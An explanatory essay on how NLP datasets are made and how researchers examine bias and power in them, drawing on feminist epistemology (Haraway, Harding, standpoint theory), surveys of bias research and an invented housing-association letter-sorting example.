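# Power and situatedness in language data: how researchers examine who shapes NLP datasets and systems

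## How a language dataset is made, and where people make choices

Natural language processing (NLP) is the building and study of computer systems that handle human language, such as spam filters, translation programs and chatbots. Most of these systems learn from a corpus, a collection of text or speech that somebody gathered for research or training. Many tasks also need annotation, in which people or models label text (as "hateful" or "not hateful", for instance) so that a system can learn which label goes with which text.

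The people who write the text in a language dataset are usually not the people who select and label it. Some NLP researchers ask whether these datasets carry power relations, meaning lasting inequalities in who can decide, define or benefit, and who must accept the result. In *Situated Data, Situated Systems*, Havens, Terras and colleagues (2020) proposed a procedure for examining those relations during research. Their argument depends on how datasets are made in practice.

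In this invented example, a housing association (a non-profit landlord) rents out 6,000 homes and receives about 200 letters a week from tenants, which three office workers read in order of arrival. The managers hire a small software firm to build a program that sorts the letters into "urgent" and "routine" and adds a note on tone, such as "calm" or "abusive", so that staff know what to expect when they ring back. The association has kept eight years of scanned letters and the date of each reply. In one letter, a tenant apologises for writing again, thanks the office for last year's boiler, and mentions in the last line that black mould has reached the baby's cot.

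### From a task to a set of labels

A program can't learn to "deal with the urgent letters first" until somebody turns that instruction into a question about a quantity in the records, and the available records limit which questions can be asked. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019) describes this process from six months of fieldwork with a corporate data science team. One of the company's subsidiaries sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and a manager there asked for better "quality" leads. Staff first took quality to mean that a particular dealer would finance the person. Few dealers shared their decisions, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for only about a tenth of the leads and only as ranges. Business analysts then supplied a rule of thumb that dealers tend to approve people with scores above 500. By the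 end, "quality" meant a credit score above 500, and the company halted the project when the models could not predict even that. Managers, analysts and data scientists had arrived at this definition together without planning to, largely because of the data they had.

The housing association has to take the same step. "Urgent" could mean that a letter describes a danger to health, which somebody would have to read the letter to determine. It could also mean that staff answered similar letters quickly in the past, which the firm can look up at no cost. The managers decide to have the office workers label 2,000 letters by hand and to use reply times as a proxy for urgency in the rest.

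Developers usually do the next step, which is to search for text. Orr and Crawford (2024), in *The social construction of datasets*, interviewed 18 people who had made well-known datasets, most of them at universities and non-profits. Many collected as much as possible by default. Other choices depended on money and deadlines. A team that recorded people assembling IKEA furniture had wanted a balance of men and women, but kept a surplus of men because it could not afford to throw recordings away. Suresh and Guttag (2019), in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, add that practitioners often skip collection and use an existing dataset. The software firm does roughly this by taking the scanned letters and leaving out phone calls and visits to the front desk, for which the association kept no transcripts.

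Developers then filter the text, mostly with automatic rules, because there is too much to read. The makers of C4, a large corpus of web pages, wanted to remove pornography and applied a public list of obscene words unchanged. One of them told Orr and Crawford that editing the list would have introduced the team's own beliefs about what is bad. Using someone else's list doesn't seem to avoid this problem, since the team still chose to use it. In the housing project, the firm drops scans that its text-recognition software cannot read and every letter not written in English.

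The project's leaders also write the annotation scheme (the list of labels) and the guidelines for when to use each one. In *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild*, Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych (2023) reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, including 298 in which people labelled or wrote text. They recommend testing the guidelines on a small batch first and revising them where annotators have trouble. Of the 298 papers, only 22% mentioned such a pilot, and 60% described or published their scheme in some form. For the rest, outsiders may be unable to find out what the labels meant. The sample leans towards popular datasets, so Klie and colleagues expect worse results for datasets in general.

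The repairs manager writes the association's guideline, under which a letter is urgent if it reports a danger to health or safety within two days. The three office workers label the letters between other duties, and nobody thinks of asking a tenant. Other projects might hire crowdworkers, who take small paid tasks online, or bring in experts.

Suppose three annotators read a letter about mould, and one marks it urgent while two mark it routine. The firm building the dataset needs one label per letter, so it uses the majority's, and the finished dataset doesn't show that anyone disagreed. Majority voting is the most common way of merging labels in the papers that Klie and colleagues read, at 34%. In another 14%, someone settled the labels by hand, and in 46% of the labelling datasets, the paper did not make clear how the labels were merged.

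Before merging, a careful team measures inter-annotator agreement, which is how often different annotators give the same item the same label. The raw percentage can flatter. Suppose two of the office workers each mark 90 letters out of 100 as routine and 10 as urgent, and their labels match on 90 letters. Two people labelling at random in those proportions would already match on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa, a standard correction, divides the agreement above chance by the largest possible agreement above chance:

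(0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the agreement expected by chance, so 0.44 is middling. Raw agreement was 90%, but the annotators agreed on only 5 of the 15 letters that at least one of them thought urgent. In a survey by Klie and colleagues, about half of the papers with human annotators reported any agreement measure, and about half of those gave the number without interpreting it. A low value can come from careless annotators or from a question on which sensible people differ, and the value alone is not enough to tell which.

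### Training, testing and release

Developers split the labelled data into a training set, which the program learns from, and a test set, which they keep back to measure its errors at the end. They also choose what to count as success. If nine letters in ten are routine, a program that marks every letter "routine" is 90% accurate but misses every urgent letter, so the firm has to decide how many false alarms it will accept to avoid missing one. It also sets the score above which a letter goes to the top of the pile.

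A model can score well on a test even when its labels are flawed, because developers usually label the test set by the same process as the training set. Passi and Barocas give the example of arrests, which developers of policing software often use as a proxy for crime even though police do not arrest all groups in proportion to the crimes those groups commit. A model that predicts arrests well will get a high test score even if it predicts crime poorly, because the test data also use arrests as the proxy.

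Releasing a dataset involves people who may never have looked at the text. Corporate dataset creators told Orr and Crawford that lawyers decided a dataset's final form. Google's legal department let the makers of C4 publish instructions for rebuilding the corpus, but not the corpus itself. The creators had little control after release. One said there was no practical way to enforce the terms of use, and several thought responsibility lay with whoever used the data. In the invented case, the association lets the software firm keep the labelled letters, with names removed, and the firm later sells the sorter to other landlords.

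The stages of making a dataset don't follow a simple sequence. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (2020) borrows its stages from software engineering and ends with maintenance, which continues after release. *AI Competitions and Benchmarks* (2024) describes a cycle and notes that in small projects a few people fill several roles. At the software firm, one developer might well do the filtering, training and testing.

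### Three kinds of bias and two kinds of harm

In 1996, Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum published the most widely used account of bias in computer systems. They define a system as biased if it discriminates both systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A fault that delays letters at random is not bias, because it isn't systematic. They distinguish three kinds of bias by where it comes from.

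- Preexisting bias comes from society and is there before anyone writes a line of code. If office workers have for years replied faster to tenants who write like solicitors, the reply times contain that habit, and a program that learns from reply times will pick it up.
- Technical bias comes from technical limits and decisions. The firm's text-recognition software fails on a lot of handwriting, so tenants who write by hand drop out of the training data.
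- Emergent bias appears in use, when the users or the setting differ from those the designers had in mind. Another landlord buys the sorter and applies it to text messages, and the program, having learned from full-page letters, ranks short messages as routine.

Distinguishing technical bias from preexisting bias is useful because the remedies differ. Suresh and Guttag imagine an engineer whose smile detector misses too many women's smiles. She adds more pictures of women, and the problem shrinks. Her colleague, whose hiring model underrates women, adds data on more job candidates, but nothing changes because the human ratings he uses as labels are skewed. Similarly, more handwritten letters might reduce the housing association's technical bias, but more reply times from the same office would not reduce its preexisting bias.

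Researchers classify harms separately from the sources of bias, mostly following a division that Solon Barocas and colleagues made in 2017. An allocative harm occurs when a system withholds resources or opportunities from some group, as when tenants wait longer for repairs because the program wrongly ranks their letters as routine. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) counts services among the things that a system can distribute unfairly. A representational harm occurs when a system demeans or stereotypes people because of who they are. The program would do this if it tagged letters in a particular dialect as "abusive" regardless of their content, even if the tenants who wrote them got their repairs on time.

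*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (2023) argues that language systems are less prone to allocative harm because organisations do not typically use them to hand out resources. The letter sorter is an exception, and it also shows how representational harm can lead to allocative harm, since staff may put off ringing a tenant whom the program has labelled abusive. Havens and colleagues describe the same process in general terms, with biased language leading to representational harm, then to unequal performance, and then to the denial of a resource.

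### How training a language model differs

A current language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, starts from far more text than anyone could label. Olmo 3 is a useful example because its makers, at the Allen Institute for AI, published the data and code for every stage. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) began with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They removed spam and adult sites, pages of unsuitable length and everything a classifier did not recognise as English, which left 38.8 billion. Removing duplicates reduced this to 9.7 billion.

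A second classifier then scored each page for "quality". The team had trained it to favour text that resembles chatbot conversations and answers to questions, and they repeated the highest-scoring pages up to seven times in the training data. To set the balance of topics, they trained many small models on different mixtures and looked for the mixture with the best predicted results on a set of test tasks. This greatly raised the share of science and software pages. When they used test tasks that stressed other skills, the procedure produced different mixtures, so the people who choose the tests have a large influence on what goes into the training data.

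In later stages, developers train the model on example answers and on preference judgments, which mark the better of two answers to the same question. People or other models can make these judgments. For the reasoning version of Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues took the preferred answer in each pair from one model and the rejected answer from a model about fifty times smaller, relying on the difference in ability instead of having anyone compare the answers. In the final stage, another model graded some of the answers. People still set the rules, such as when the team chose example answers for imitation and discarded those whose reasoning showed an excess of Chinese characters or Chinese political values.

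Commercial developers use similar sources. Anthropic describes the training data of Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, as a proprietary mix of public web information, public and private datasets, and synthetic data from other models. Nearly all the people who wrote the web pages in such a mix did so for some other purpose and had no part in deciding what the developers would keep.

The web corpus and the box of tenants' letters raise the same two questions. Do datasets embed power relations, and how can a researcher examine them?

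## Situated knowledge: the claim that all data come from somewhere

Havens and colleagues think that datasets embed power relations, partly on philosophical grounds. They argue that all language is biased because it records interpretations that people made in a specific time, place and worldview. If they are right, the software firm can know that the tenants' letters are biased without reading them, and no amount of cleaning will remove the bias. That is a strong conclusion to draw from a premise about language, so it helps to look at where the premise came from.

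### Haraway and the view from nowhere

Havens and colleagues took the idea from Donna Haraway, a historian of science. In *Situated Knowledges*, Haraway (1988) argued with two groups. One held that an objective observer has no position, which Haraway called "the god trick of seeing everything from nowhere". The other group, fellow critics of science, treated every scientific claim as a move in a power struggle. Haraway shared many of their suspicions but worried that they had left themselves no way to say that anything was true.

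Haraway's solution was to think about how eyes and cameras work. Technicians assembled the coffee-table photograph of Jupiter from a space probe's digital signals and enhanced the colours, though it looks like a plain record of what was there. A dog sees few colours but smells a great deal. Every sense organ or instrument picks up some things and misses others. Anyone who relies on the photograph should therefore know what the equipment did, and whoever made it should be answerable for it, even though being partial doesn't make it false.

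Situated knowledge is the idea that people always produce knowledge from a particular place, time and social position. Haraway offered it as an account of objectivity, and she criticized relativism as strongly as the "god trick" of claiming to see everything from nowhere. She called relativism "a way of being nowhere while claiming to be everywhere equally", because treating all positions as equal also spares people from saying where they stand.

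### Harding and the assumptions that everyone shares

When several teams repeat an experiment, they can often detect the peculiar values of one team, because its results differ from the others'. In *Rethinking Standpoint Epistemology*, the philosopher Sandra Harding (1993) pointed out that this works only for values on which the teams differ. If every team shares an assumption, repeating the experiment won't reveal it.

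High inter-annotator agreement can reflect an assumption that the annotators share. Suppose three office workers sort tenants' letters into urgent and routine, and all three believe that tenants in real trouble say so in the first line. If a letter mentions mould and a baby's cot only further down, all three will mark it as routine, and the agreement score will go up.

Harding's remedy was "strong objectivity", which requires researchers to examine themselves and their communities as critically as they examine whatever they study. They must also examine how they chose the problem and defined key terms, which many philosophers had placed outside the scope of scientific method. Harding thought the usual standard of objectivity was too lax because it left these early decisions unchecked.

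People can't easily see an assumption that everyone around them shares, so Harding advised starting research from the lives of those whom the social order marginalises. For example, the sociologist Dorothy Smith pointed out that women do most of the work of looking after bodies and the places where bodies live, and that the better they do it, the less the men in administrative jobs notice that it is work. A researcher who starts from these women's daily lives will ask why the work falls to them and how this affects the economy and the family. Harding wrote that marginal lives supply the problems and the research agenda but "not the solutions". The answers may lie elsewhere, for instance with policymakers.

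At the housing association, this would mean starting from the experience of the tenant with the mould and asking why a letter about a health hazard opens with an apology, and why the guideline counts only dangers within two days when mould does its damage over months. The repairs manager would still need medical evidence and repair records to answer these questions.

### Three claims that people run together

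Harding's advice belongs to standpoint theory, the view that social position affects what people can know and that inquiry can be improved by starting from marginalised lives. The theory developed from Hegel's writing on master and slave, through Marx and Lukács on factory workers, to feminist writers of the 1970s. It combines three claims, and a person can accept some without accepting the others.

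One claim is that knowledge depends on social position. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Standpoint Theory* illustrates this with an example from Terri Elliot, in which one person walks up to a building and sees the entrance, while a wheelchair user sees a flight of stairs and no ramp, and neither is mistaken. Critics sometimes miss the claim's limits. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Epistemology and Philosophy of Science*, feminist epistemologists do not say that gender affects anyone's knowledge that 2 + 2 = 4 or that grass is green.

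A bolder claim is that some positions give better access to some facts. Nobody disputes a mild form of this, since mechanics know more than drivers about what is wrong with a car. Standpoint theorists extend it to subordinated groups, who often have to understand the dominant group's world as well as their own to get by. Māori people had to learn English to survive colonisation, while the colonisers could manage without learning Māori. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists what anyone making such a claim should specify, including who has the advantage, over whom, on which subjects, because of what feature of their position, and how others can come to share it. The list is useful for people who say "ask the tenants", because tenants who live with mould know better than the office how fast it spreads and what it does to a household, but have no special knowledge of how many repair crews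 are free.

The remaining claim is that a standpoint has to be achieved. Everyone has a perspective, but standpoint theorists use "standpoint" only for the critical understanding that a group reaches by reflecting on its situation and struggling to change it. Haraway warned that seeing "from below" takes at least as much skill as using the most advanced scientific instruments, and that the views of subordinated people need criticism like any others. It also follows that outsiders can learn. Harding often pointed out that Hegel was not a slave, yet he saw the importance of understanding the master-slave relationship from the slave's position. So if the software firm hires three tenants to label letters, it gains their perspectives, which may well be useful, but not a standpoint in this sense.

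### The argument applied to language

With its unstated steps filled in, the argument about datasets runs like this:

1. Language records how people interpret the world.
2. People interpret the world from a particular time, place and social position.
3. A language dataset consists of language that people have selected and often labelled.
4. So no language dataset is neutral.
5. So nobody can fully remove the bias from a language dataset.

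The claim that language records interpretation is nearly true. A tenant may also use a letter to make requests, apologise or complain, but each of these involves a view of the situation. Machine-written training text is a harder case, since no person interpreted anything in writing it. But human interpretation still shapes it indirectly, because the models that produced it learned from people's writing, and people chose the prompts and filters.

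Interpretation depends on position much more in some cases than in others. Harding applied the point even to electrons, because scientists encounter them only through concepts and questions inherited from earlier scientists. This seems right about the questions, but it gives no reason to expect a landlord and a tenant to read the date stamp on a letter differently.

The premise about datasets is the most solid. A dataset can come from a very particular place even when its sentences hardly do. Even if every letter were a list of bare facts, the firm would still have left out phone calls and letters in other languages.

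Step 4 holds if "neutral" means "from no position", but language that isn't neutral in this sense isn't necessarily biased. Havens and colleagues define biased language as language that creates or reinforces inequitable power relations, harming some people through simplified, dehumanising or judgmental words and favouring others. "The boiler is in the kitchen cupboard" comes from somebody, somewhere, but fits no part of that definition. Their statement that all language is biased is true only if "biased" means "situated". Their account of how biased language does harm relies on the narrower definition, and the premises don't show that all situated language meets it.

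They could reply that harmless sentences can add up to a harmful dataset. Even if each letter is fair, a sorter trained on the collection may still neglect people who phone. That can happen, but it depends on how the firm put the collection together and what the program does with it, so somebody has to check. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a bias limiting, but not erroneous, when research conducted under it avoids clear error and succeeds at some things, while rival research succeeds at others. A corpus of letters is limited in this way. It may be good for sorting letters, but it produces errors when the next landlord uses the sorter on text messages.

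The conclusion that "nobody can fully remove the bias" has the same ambiguity. It holds in the wide sense, because nobody can produce a dataset without making choices. Whether somebody can remove a particular harmful pattern is an empirical question, and Havens and colleagues cite two discouraging cases. Webster and co-authors built a collection of ambiguous pronouns as an unbiased source for training, but in correcting one slant they added the assumption that everyone is either a man or a woman. Gonen and Goldberg found that methods for taking gender bias out of word embeddings (the lists of numbers that programs use to represent words) mostly hid it. These two cases, from 2018 and 2019, can't show that every such effort must fail, and removing even half of the harm is worthwhile.

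### "Disembodied Machine Learning"

In *Disembodied Machine Learning*, Waseem, Lulz and colleagues (2021) apply Haraway's argument to the whole process of building an NLP system. They object to the habit of treating bias as a finite quantity that engineers can isolate and then minimise like a model's error. In their view, people make subjective choices at every stage and then forget that anyone made them. They call the result "disembodied", meaning cut off from the people and settings that produced it.

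Waseem and colleagues look for situatedness in the designer, the data and the model. Designers build their own experience into the methods they create for other people's data. A more diverse team may notice discriminatory results sooner, Waseem and colleagues say, but diversity alone doesn't make its members ask how their positions shape the work. Annotators may label text without knowing how it will be used. The model can reflect only the positions in its training data, so more data will not make a system fairer unless developers ask whose language they are adding.

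Translation is their clearest example. English "doctor" and "nurse" can refer to anyone, but a stereotyped system translates them into German as "Arzt", a male doctor, and "Krankenschwester", a female nurse. Either choice may be right in a particular conversation, but the sentence alone often doesn't show whether it is. Most training and evaluation methods still assume one correct answer. Text simplification has a similar problem. Annotators mark words as easy or difficult, but difficulty varies with a reader's first language and with dyslexia, so a majority vote can't be right for everybody.

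Waseem and colleagues think models that take more account of context, or that learn to predict something about the writer, can help somewhat. They still conclude that mitigating biases is "near-impossible" and that debiasing methods correct only a fraction of them. Their position paper argues from examples and offers no way to tell how large that fraction is, so it could be trivial or could include most of the biases that hurt people.

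Waseem and colleagues call the quest for objectivity redundant, which goes further than the Haraway essay they build on. Haraway wrote that "only partial perspective promises objective vision", and Harding wanted more objectivity than scientists were used to. The difference matters to a team producing labels, because if objectivity is redundant, it is hard to say why the team should prefer one set of labels to another. A team trying to strengthen objectivity has a definite job, which is to look for assumptions that its members share and test them.

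### Objections

Critics often complain that the claim refutes itself, because if all knowledge is situated, so is the knowledge that all knowledge is situated. Harding readily accepted that her own theory was situated, describing standpoint theory as a product of its time and expecting something more useful to replace it. The complaint would undermine the claim only if a situated claim couldn't be true, and neither Harding nor Haraway believed that. Harding responded similarly to the charge of relativism, arguing that people can hold different beliefs without those beliefs being equally good. A sexist theory and its denial can't both be right, just as the earth can't be both flat and round.

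Harding therefore still has to explain what makes one situated view better than another. The philosopher Louise Antony named this difficulty the "bias paradox". According to Antony (2022) in *The Importance of Being Partial*, feminist critics argued that nobody can be impartial but also condemned male scholars for being partial. If everyone is partial, it is unclear what the men did wrong. Heikes (2004), in *The bias paradox*, argues that anyone who gives up on absolute objectivity faces this problem, feminist or not. Havens and colleagues face it too. If all language is biased, then an insulting description and a respectful one are both biased, and calling a description biased gives no reason to change it.

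Antony's own answer is that bias is a tendency, neither good nor bad in itself. Biases do damage when they operate in the wrong setting. A stage magician can delight an audience with a biased coin, but it is wrong to bet with it against people who think it is fair. People couldn't learn anything without biases, because any finite body of evidence fits an unlimited number of hypotheses, and something has to make people take a few of them seriously. Antony's examples include the preference for simpler explanations and, following Noam Chomsky, the inborn expectations about grammar that let small children learn to speak.

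This applies well to the letter sorter, which can learn only by assuming that new letters will resemble old ones. The assumption is harmless if the old labels were sound, but misleading if staff used to favour tenants who wrote like solicitors. The firm should ask whether this tendency leads to mistakes or unfair treatment in this setting, not whether the program is biased.

Answering that question still requires a standard, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that feminist philosophers have proposed. One is to use values to choose which truths are worth having, and evidence to determine what is true. Another, developed by Helen Longino, is to have people with different biases criticise one another, so that they catch bad biases even though no individual is unbiased. The boldest is that some values, including feminist ones, are correct. Longino's looks the easiest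 for a dataset project to adopt, because a team can let outsiders criticise its guidelines without first settling whose values are right.

Susan Haack and a 2003 collection edited by Cassandra Pinnick, Noretta Koertge and Robert Almeder made a harsher criticism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these critics say that feminist epistemology confuses facts with values and will end up suppressing truths that don't suit the feminist cause. Haack also objected to the idea that women think in an intuitive, holistic way, which looked like an old stereotype presented as praise. Defenders answer that they require openness to criticism from every side, which rules out censorship, and that the idea of a feminine style of thinking was held only briefly, in the 1980s, and was disputed even then. Elizabeth Anderson, who wrote the encyclopedia entry, has taken a side in this dispute.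 She also wrote a review of the Pinnick collection called "How Not to Criticize Feminist Epistemology".

The criticism would apply to any project that accepted a label because of who gave it, or that expected all annotators from one group to think alike. It mostly doesn't apply to Harding, who holds that marginal lives supply questions, which must then be answered with evidence. Harding's claim that values which advance democracy have "systematically" led to less distorted beliefs is easier to challenge, because it generalises about the history of science and is supported largely by case studies. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites one in which archaeologists who paid attention to gender widened the evidence on netting, basketry and skeletal remains, and their field had to re-examine established hypotheses. It is a good case, but it doesn't show how often the approach succeeds.

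Critics of standpoint theory also questioned how to choose which marginalised lives to start from. Longino objected that the theory has no non-circular way to decide which standpoints to privilege, since whoever decides also has a standpoint. Other critics suspected that "women's experience" meant the experience of white, middle-class academics. Harding replied that no single life is the ideal starting point, and that researchers should start from all the lives that a society marginalises in different ways, even where these conflict.

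That is a lot to ask of a firm with three annotators and a deadline. The association's marginalized tenants would not all want the same program. They include tenants whose letters the firm dropped because they weren't in English, tenants who phone because writing is hard for them, and tenants who gave up complaining years ago.

Later standpoint theorists make a weaker claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Alison Wylie found a consensus by 2003 that no standpoint deserves automatic privilege. They still hold that people who belong to a subordinated group, and who also need to know how the dominant group works, sometimes have an advantage on particular problems. On this view, which group has the advantage depends on the problem. To find out what the dropped letters contained, the firm should ask the people who wrote them and be ready to act on the answer. Bueter (2024),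 in *Feminist Philosophy of Science*, argues that a research community needs diversity of both social position and values, but that this diversity does little good unless the community's institutions also counter the unfair treatment of some people as sources of knowledge.

### Three labelling tasks

How much annotators' social position matters depends on what they are labelling. It seems to matter least for parts of speech, since it probably makes no difference to whether "boiler" is a noun once a project has fixed its list of labels. But the list itself can favour some kinds of English. Waseem and colleagues discuss the tags of the Penn Treebank, the usual standard for English, which rest on a linguistic theory and suit the kinds of English behind that theory better than slang or other varieties. In African American English, for example, "she be working" means that she works regularly,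 and a tag that records only the form of the verb "be" loses this meaning. Speakers of the variety have an advantage here because they know the grammar, and they need no political struggle to gain it.

Whether a post is hateful depends on the speaker's social position, because the same word can be an attack from one person and a greeting from another. Waseem and colleagues describe a dataset of offensive language in which annotators marked almost every use of the n-word as offensive or hateful. They attribute this to a white idea of respectability that leaves out the meanings African American communities have given the word. People who use a word in such ways, or who have been its targets, are well placed to say what a post means. They have less of an advantage in deciding how to label it, because that depends partly on what a website ought to allow. They may also disagree with one another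 about the label. Researchers have measured how much annotators' backgrounds affect such labels, but even a large effect wouldn't show whose label to use.

Sexism in a biography is the hardest of these to see. A library catalogue might describe a woman as "the wife of Professor Lyle, a gracious hostess who assisted with his plant collections". Every word may be true, and annotators who have read many such entries may all agree that the description isn't sexist, which is the failure Harding described. An annotator who starts from the woman's own working day might discover that she named forty species herself, which would make the omission obvious.

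Recruiting women to do the labelling would not guarantee this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that many women who know that women in general are disadvantaged have trouble recognising it in their own lives. It also says that before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, people called women humourless for objecting to the behaviour. Someone had to work out the concept before annotators could use it as a label.

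Even with the concept, an annotator still has to judge the Lyle entry. The cataloguer may have belittled a botanist, or may have accurately described a woman whom the university never allowed to be one. To tell which, the annotator needs the date of the entry, the cataloguer's sources and a list of the woman's publications, none of which is in the text to be labelled.

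## Bias and power: two descriptions of what is wrong with a dataset

Two researchers could examine the housing association's letter sorter and object to different things. One writes pairs of letters that report the same leak in different styles, finds that the sorter ranks the clumsier letters lower, and calls it biased. The other reads the contract and the meeting minutes, finds that the repairs manager alone decided what "urgent" means and that tenants can't opt out, and calls the sorter a product of unequal power. The second researcher might say this even if the first had found no difference in the rankings.

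Most NLP research on the subject has described the problem as bias. The best-known criticism of that research came from a survey that covered nearly all of it.

### What 146 papers meant by "bias"

In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) surveyed the 146 papers they could find on "bias" in NLP systems for written text. They searched the ACL Anthology, the field's main archive, for papers released before May 2020 with the keywords "bias" or "fairness", and dropped those that used the words in another sense, such as media bias. They then followed citations in both directions to find papers the keywords had missed.

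For each paper, they noted which harm the authors gave as their reason for the work and which harm the paper's technique could measure or reduce. This table leaves out 20 surveys and frameworks, and some papers count in more than one row.

| Harm or concern | Papers giving it as a motive | Papers with a technique for it |
|---|---|---|
| Allocative harm | 30 | 4 |
| Stereotyping | 50 | 58 |
| Other representational harms | 52 | 43 |
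| Questionable links between a system's behaviour and a group's typical language | 47 | 42 |
| Vague or unstated | 23 | 0 |

Thirty papers warned about allocative harm, such as software that turns down women's job applications, but only four tried to measure or reduce it. Some authors measured stereotypes in word embeddings and warned that these could affect résumé filters. This would happen only if bias in embeddings carries over to the programs that use them. Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020) tested this on hundreds of trained models in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* and found no correlation that held across tasks and languages.

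Blodgett and colleagues also found that 32% of the papers gave no apparent ethical reason for the work and often addressed only accuracy. Authors also used the same terms for different problems. "Racial bias" could mean that embeddings place African American names near unpleasant words, which concerns people whom others write about. It could also mean that a program scores tweets in African American English as more offensive than other tweets, which affects the people who write them.

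Blodgett and colleagues made three recommendations:

- Researchers should draw on work outside NLP about how language helps to keep some groups above others, and treat representational harms as harmful in themselves.
- They should state which system behaviours are harmful, in what ways, to whom and why, including the values behind that judgment.
- They should study how affected communities actually use language and live with these systems, and question the power relations between technologists and those communities. This includes asking whether to build a system at all.

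Blodgett and colleagues illustrated the recommendations with African American English. Four papers had shown that basic tools, such as part-of-speech taggers, work less well on text with features of this variety. Two papers on toxicity detection also explained the possible consequences of a high toxicity score, such as websites removing people's posts or speakers having to change how they write. None of the six discussed how American schools, landlords and courts already penalise people for speaking this way. Blodgett and colleagues also retold a story from the sociologist Ruha Benjamin, in which an Apple employee working on Siri's speech recognition asked about African American English. The employee's boss replied that Apple products were for "the premium market". An error rate could have shown that Siri worked badly for these speakers, but it would not have revealed the boss's decision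 to disregard them.

### Whether practice has changed

Later surveys suggest that many researchers cite this advice without following it. *This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) examined 90 tests that use prompts to look for bias in language models. In 11% of them the bias under study was unclear, and in 22% it was unclear how a good model would behave. *Metrics for What, Metrics for Whom* (Delobelle, Attanasio and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a different set of 146 papers that proposed bias measures. A quarter of the papers did not make clear what they meant by bias, and about a third of that quarter cited Blodgett and colleagues. Almost half (47%) mentioned no intended use for the measure.

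Su Lin Blodgett co-wrote both of these reviews, so they aren't outside checks. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) is more independent and gives a harsher assessment. Ghosh and Wilson read 189 papers spanning ten years and found that 82% did not define bias, and that only three defined it with explicit reference to the 2020 survey.

These percentages don't form a trend, because the reviewers chose different papers and applied different standards. Ghosh and Wilson counted a mathematical formula alone as no definition, which explains much of their 82%. Delobelle and colleagues found an explicit "bias statement" in 36% of the papers they read, which is some sign of improvement. Bhandari (2025), in *On The Conceptualization and Societal Impact of Cross-Cultural Bias*, concluded from 20 recent papers that authors still fail to say whom bias affects,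 but according to Bhandari's own summaries, many of those papers name a community.

There is also still a gap between the harms that motivate bias research and what its measures capture. *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?* (2025) reports tests of ten language models on two tasks that allocate something scarce. Common bias measures, such as the difference between two groups' average scores, did not reliably predict which group would lose out. In the letter sorter example, if repair crews can visit 20 homes a week, only the 20 highest-scoring letters lead to visits. Two groups of tenants can therefore have the same average score while one of them gets nearly all the visits.

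### "Why talk about bias when we mean power?"

Some researchers would find the idea of bias too narrow even if it were better defined. *Studying Up Machine Learning Data* (Miceli, Posada and Yang, 2021) starts from a 2015 case in which Facebook's software classified the names of hundreds of Indigenous users in North America as not "real", and the company cancelled their accounts. Somebody looking for bias would notice that the training data held too few Indigenous names and would add more. Miceli and colleagues don't think this is wrong, but they argue that it leaves out who gets to decide what a real name is and whether Facebook needs a real-name policy.

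Miceli and colleagues apply the argument to data quality, data work and documentation. On data quality, they criticise a common definition of data bias as a distortion that researchers can measure against reference data. This definition presupposes that some reference is true, but they hold that all data reflect somebody's worldview, which is a version of the claim that knowledge is situated. They also point out that an accurate system can still do harm. Commercial programs that guess gender from a photograph misclassified darker-skinned women far more often than lighter-skinned men. More photographs of dark-skinned people might fix that, but somebody has to collect them, and police forces with a record of targeting Black people can use the improved technology. The argument about accuracy seems stronger to me than the one about reference data.

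 For some tasks, a true reference does exist, since a speaker on a recording either said a word or didn't.

Miceli and colleagues object to studies of data work that treat annotators' personal biases as contaminating the data. Such studies assume that annotators are free to follow their own judgment, but many are poorly paid and must follow a client's instructions or risk losing the work. At the housing association, correcting for the office workers' biases would not change the guideline's two-day rule.

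They make a similar point about documentation. A standard form may include a question about whether a dataset records people's race, but a list of the categories doesn't show who chose them or how annotators assigned people to them. The forms also separate a dataset's creators from its "consumers", although a company that orders a dataset often dictates the labels.

Miceli and colleagues call their alternative "studying up", which means studying those who hold power, such as data buyers and institutions, as well as those subject to it. They took the phrase from Laura Nader, who urged her fellow anthropologists to study elites. Barabas, Doyle and colleagues (2020) had already applied the idea to research on algorithmic fairness in *Studying up*. They examined pretrial risk assessment, in which American courts use a score to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. Barabas and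 colleagues asked about the people with authority in the court system, whereas researchers usually ask whether the scores are fair to different groups of defendants.

A researcher who studied up at the housing association might measure how long managers leave different tenants waiting and find out who approved the two-day rule. This can involve as much counting as a bias test. It also needs records that the managers control and may not want to hand over.

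Miceli and colleagues want researchers who study bias to work with those who study power, and accept that reducing bias sometimes reduces harm. Because their paper is a commentary, it identifies questions that a focus on bias leaves out but does not show that asking them leads to better datasets.

### What "power" means

A researcher looking for a power relation, meaning a lasting inequality, in a dataset has to name a decision, who made it, who must accept it, and what those who must accept it can do if they object. The repairs manager has power over tenants when defining "urgent", because tenants can complain but can't change the guideline, and moving house is expensive. A clerk who misfiles one letter harms a tenant but doesn't create a power relation by doing so.

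*Mind the data gap(s)* (Markl, 2022) uses "power" to mean a social group's structural position relative to other groups. A researcher using this definition would look for differences by race, gender, class, disability and similar categories. The two definitions can give different answers about who has power. If the repairs manager is a migrant woman and the tenant is a white man born nearby, she has power over how the program labels his letter, even though her groups may have less power in society. Miceli and colleagues mostly mean power within and between organisations, such as a boss's power over an annotator. Researchers who write about "power" without saying which kind they mean repeat the mistake that Blodgett and colleagues found with "bias".

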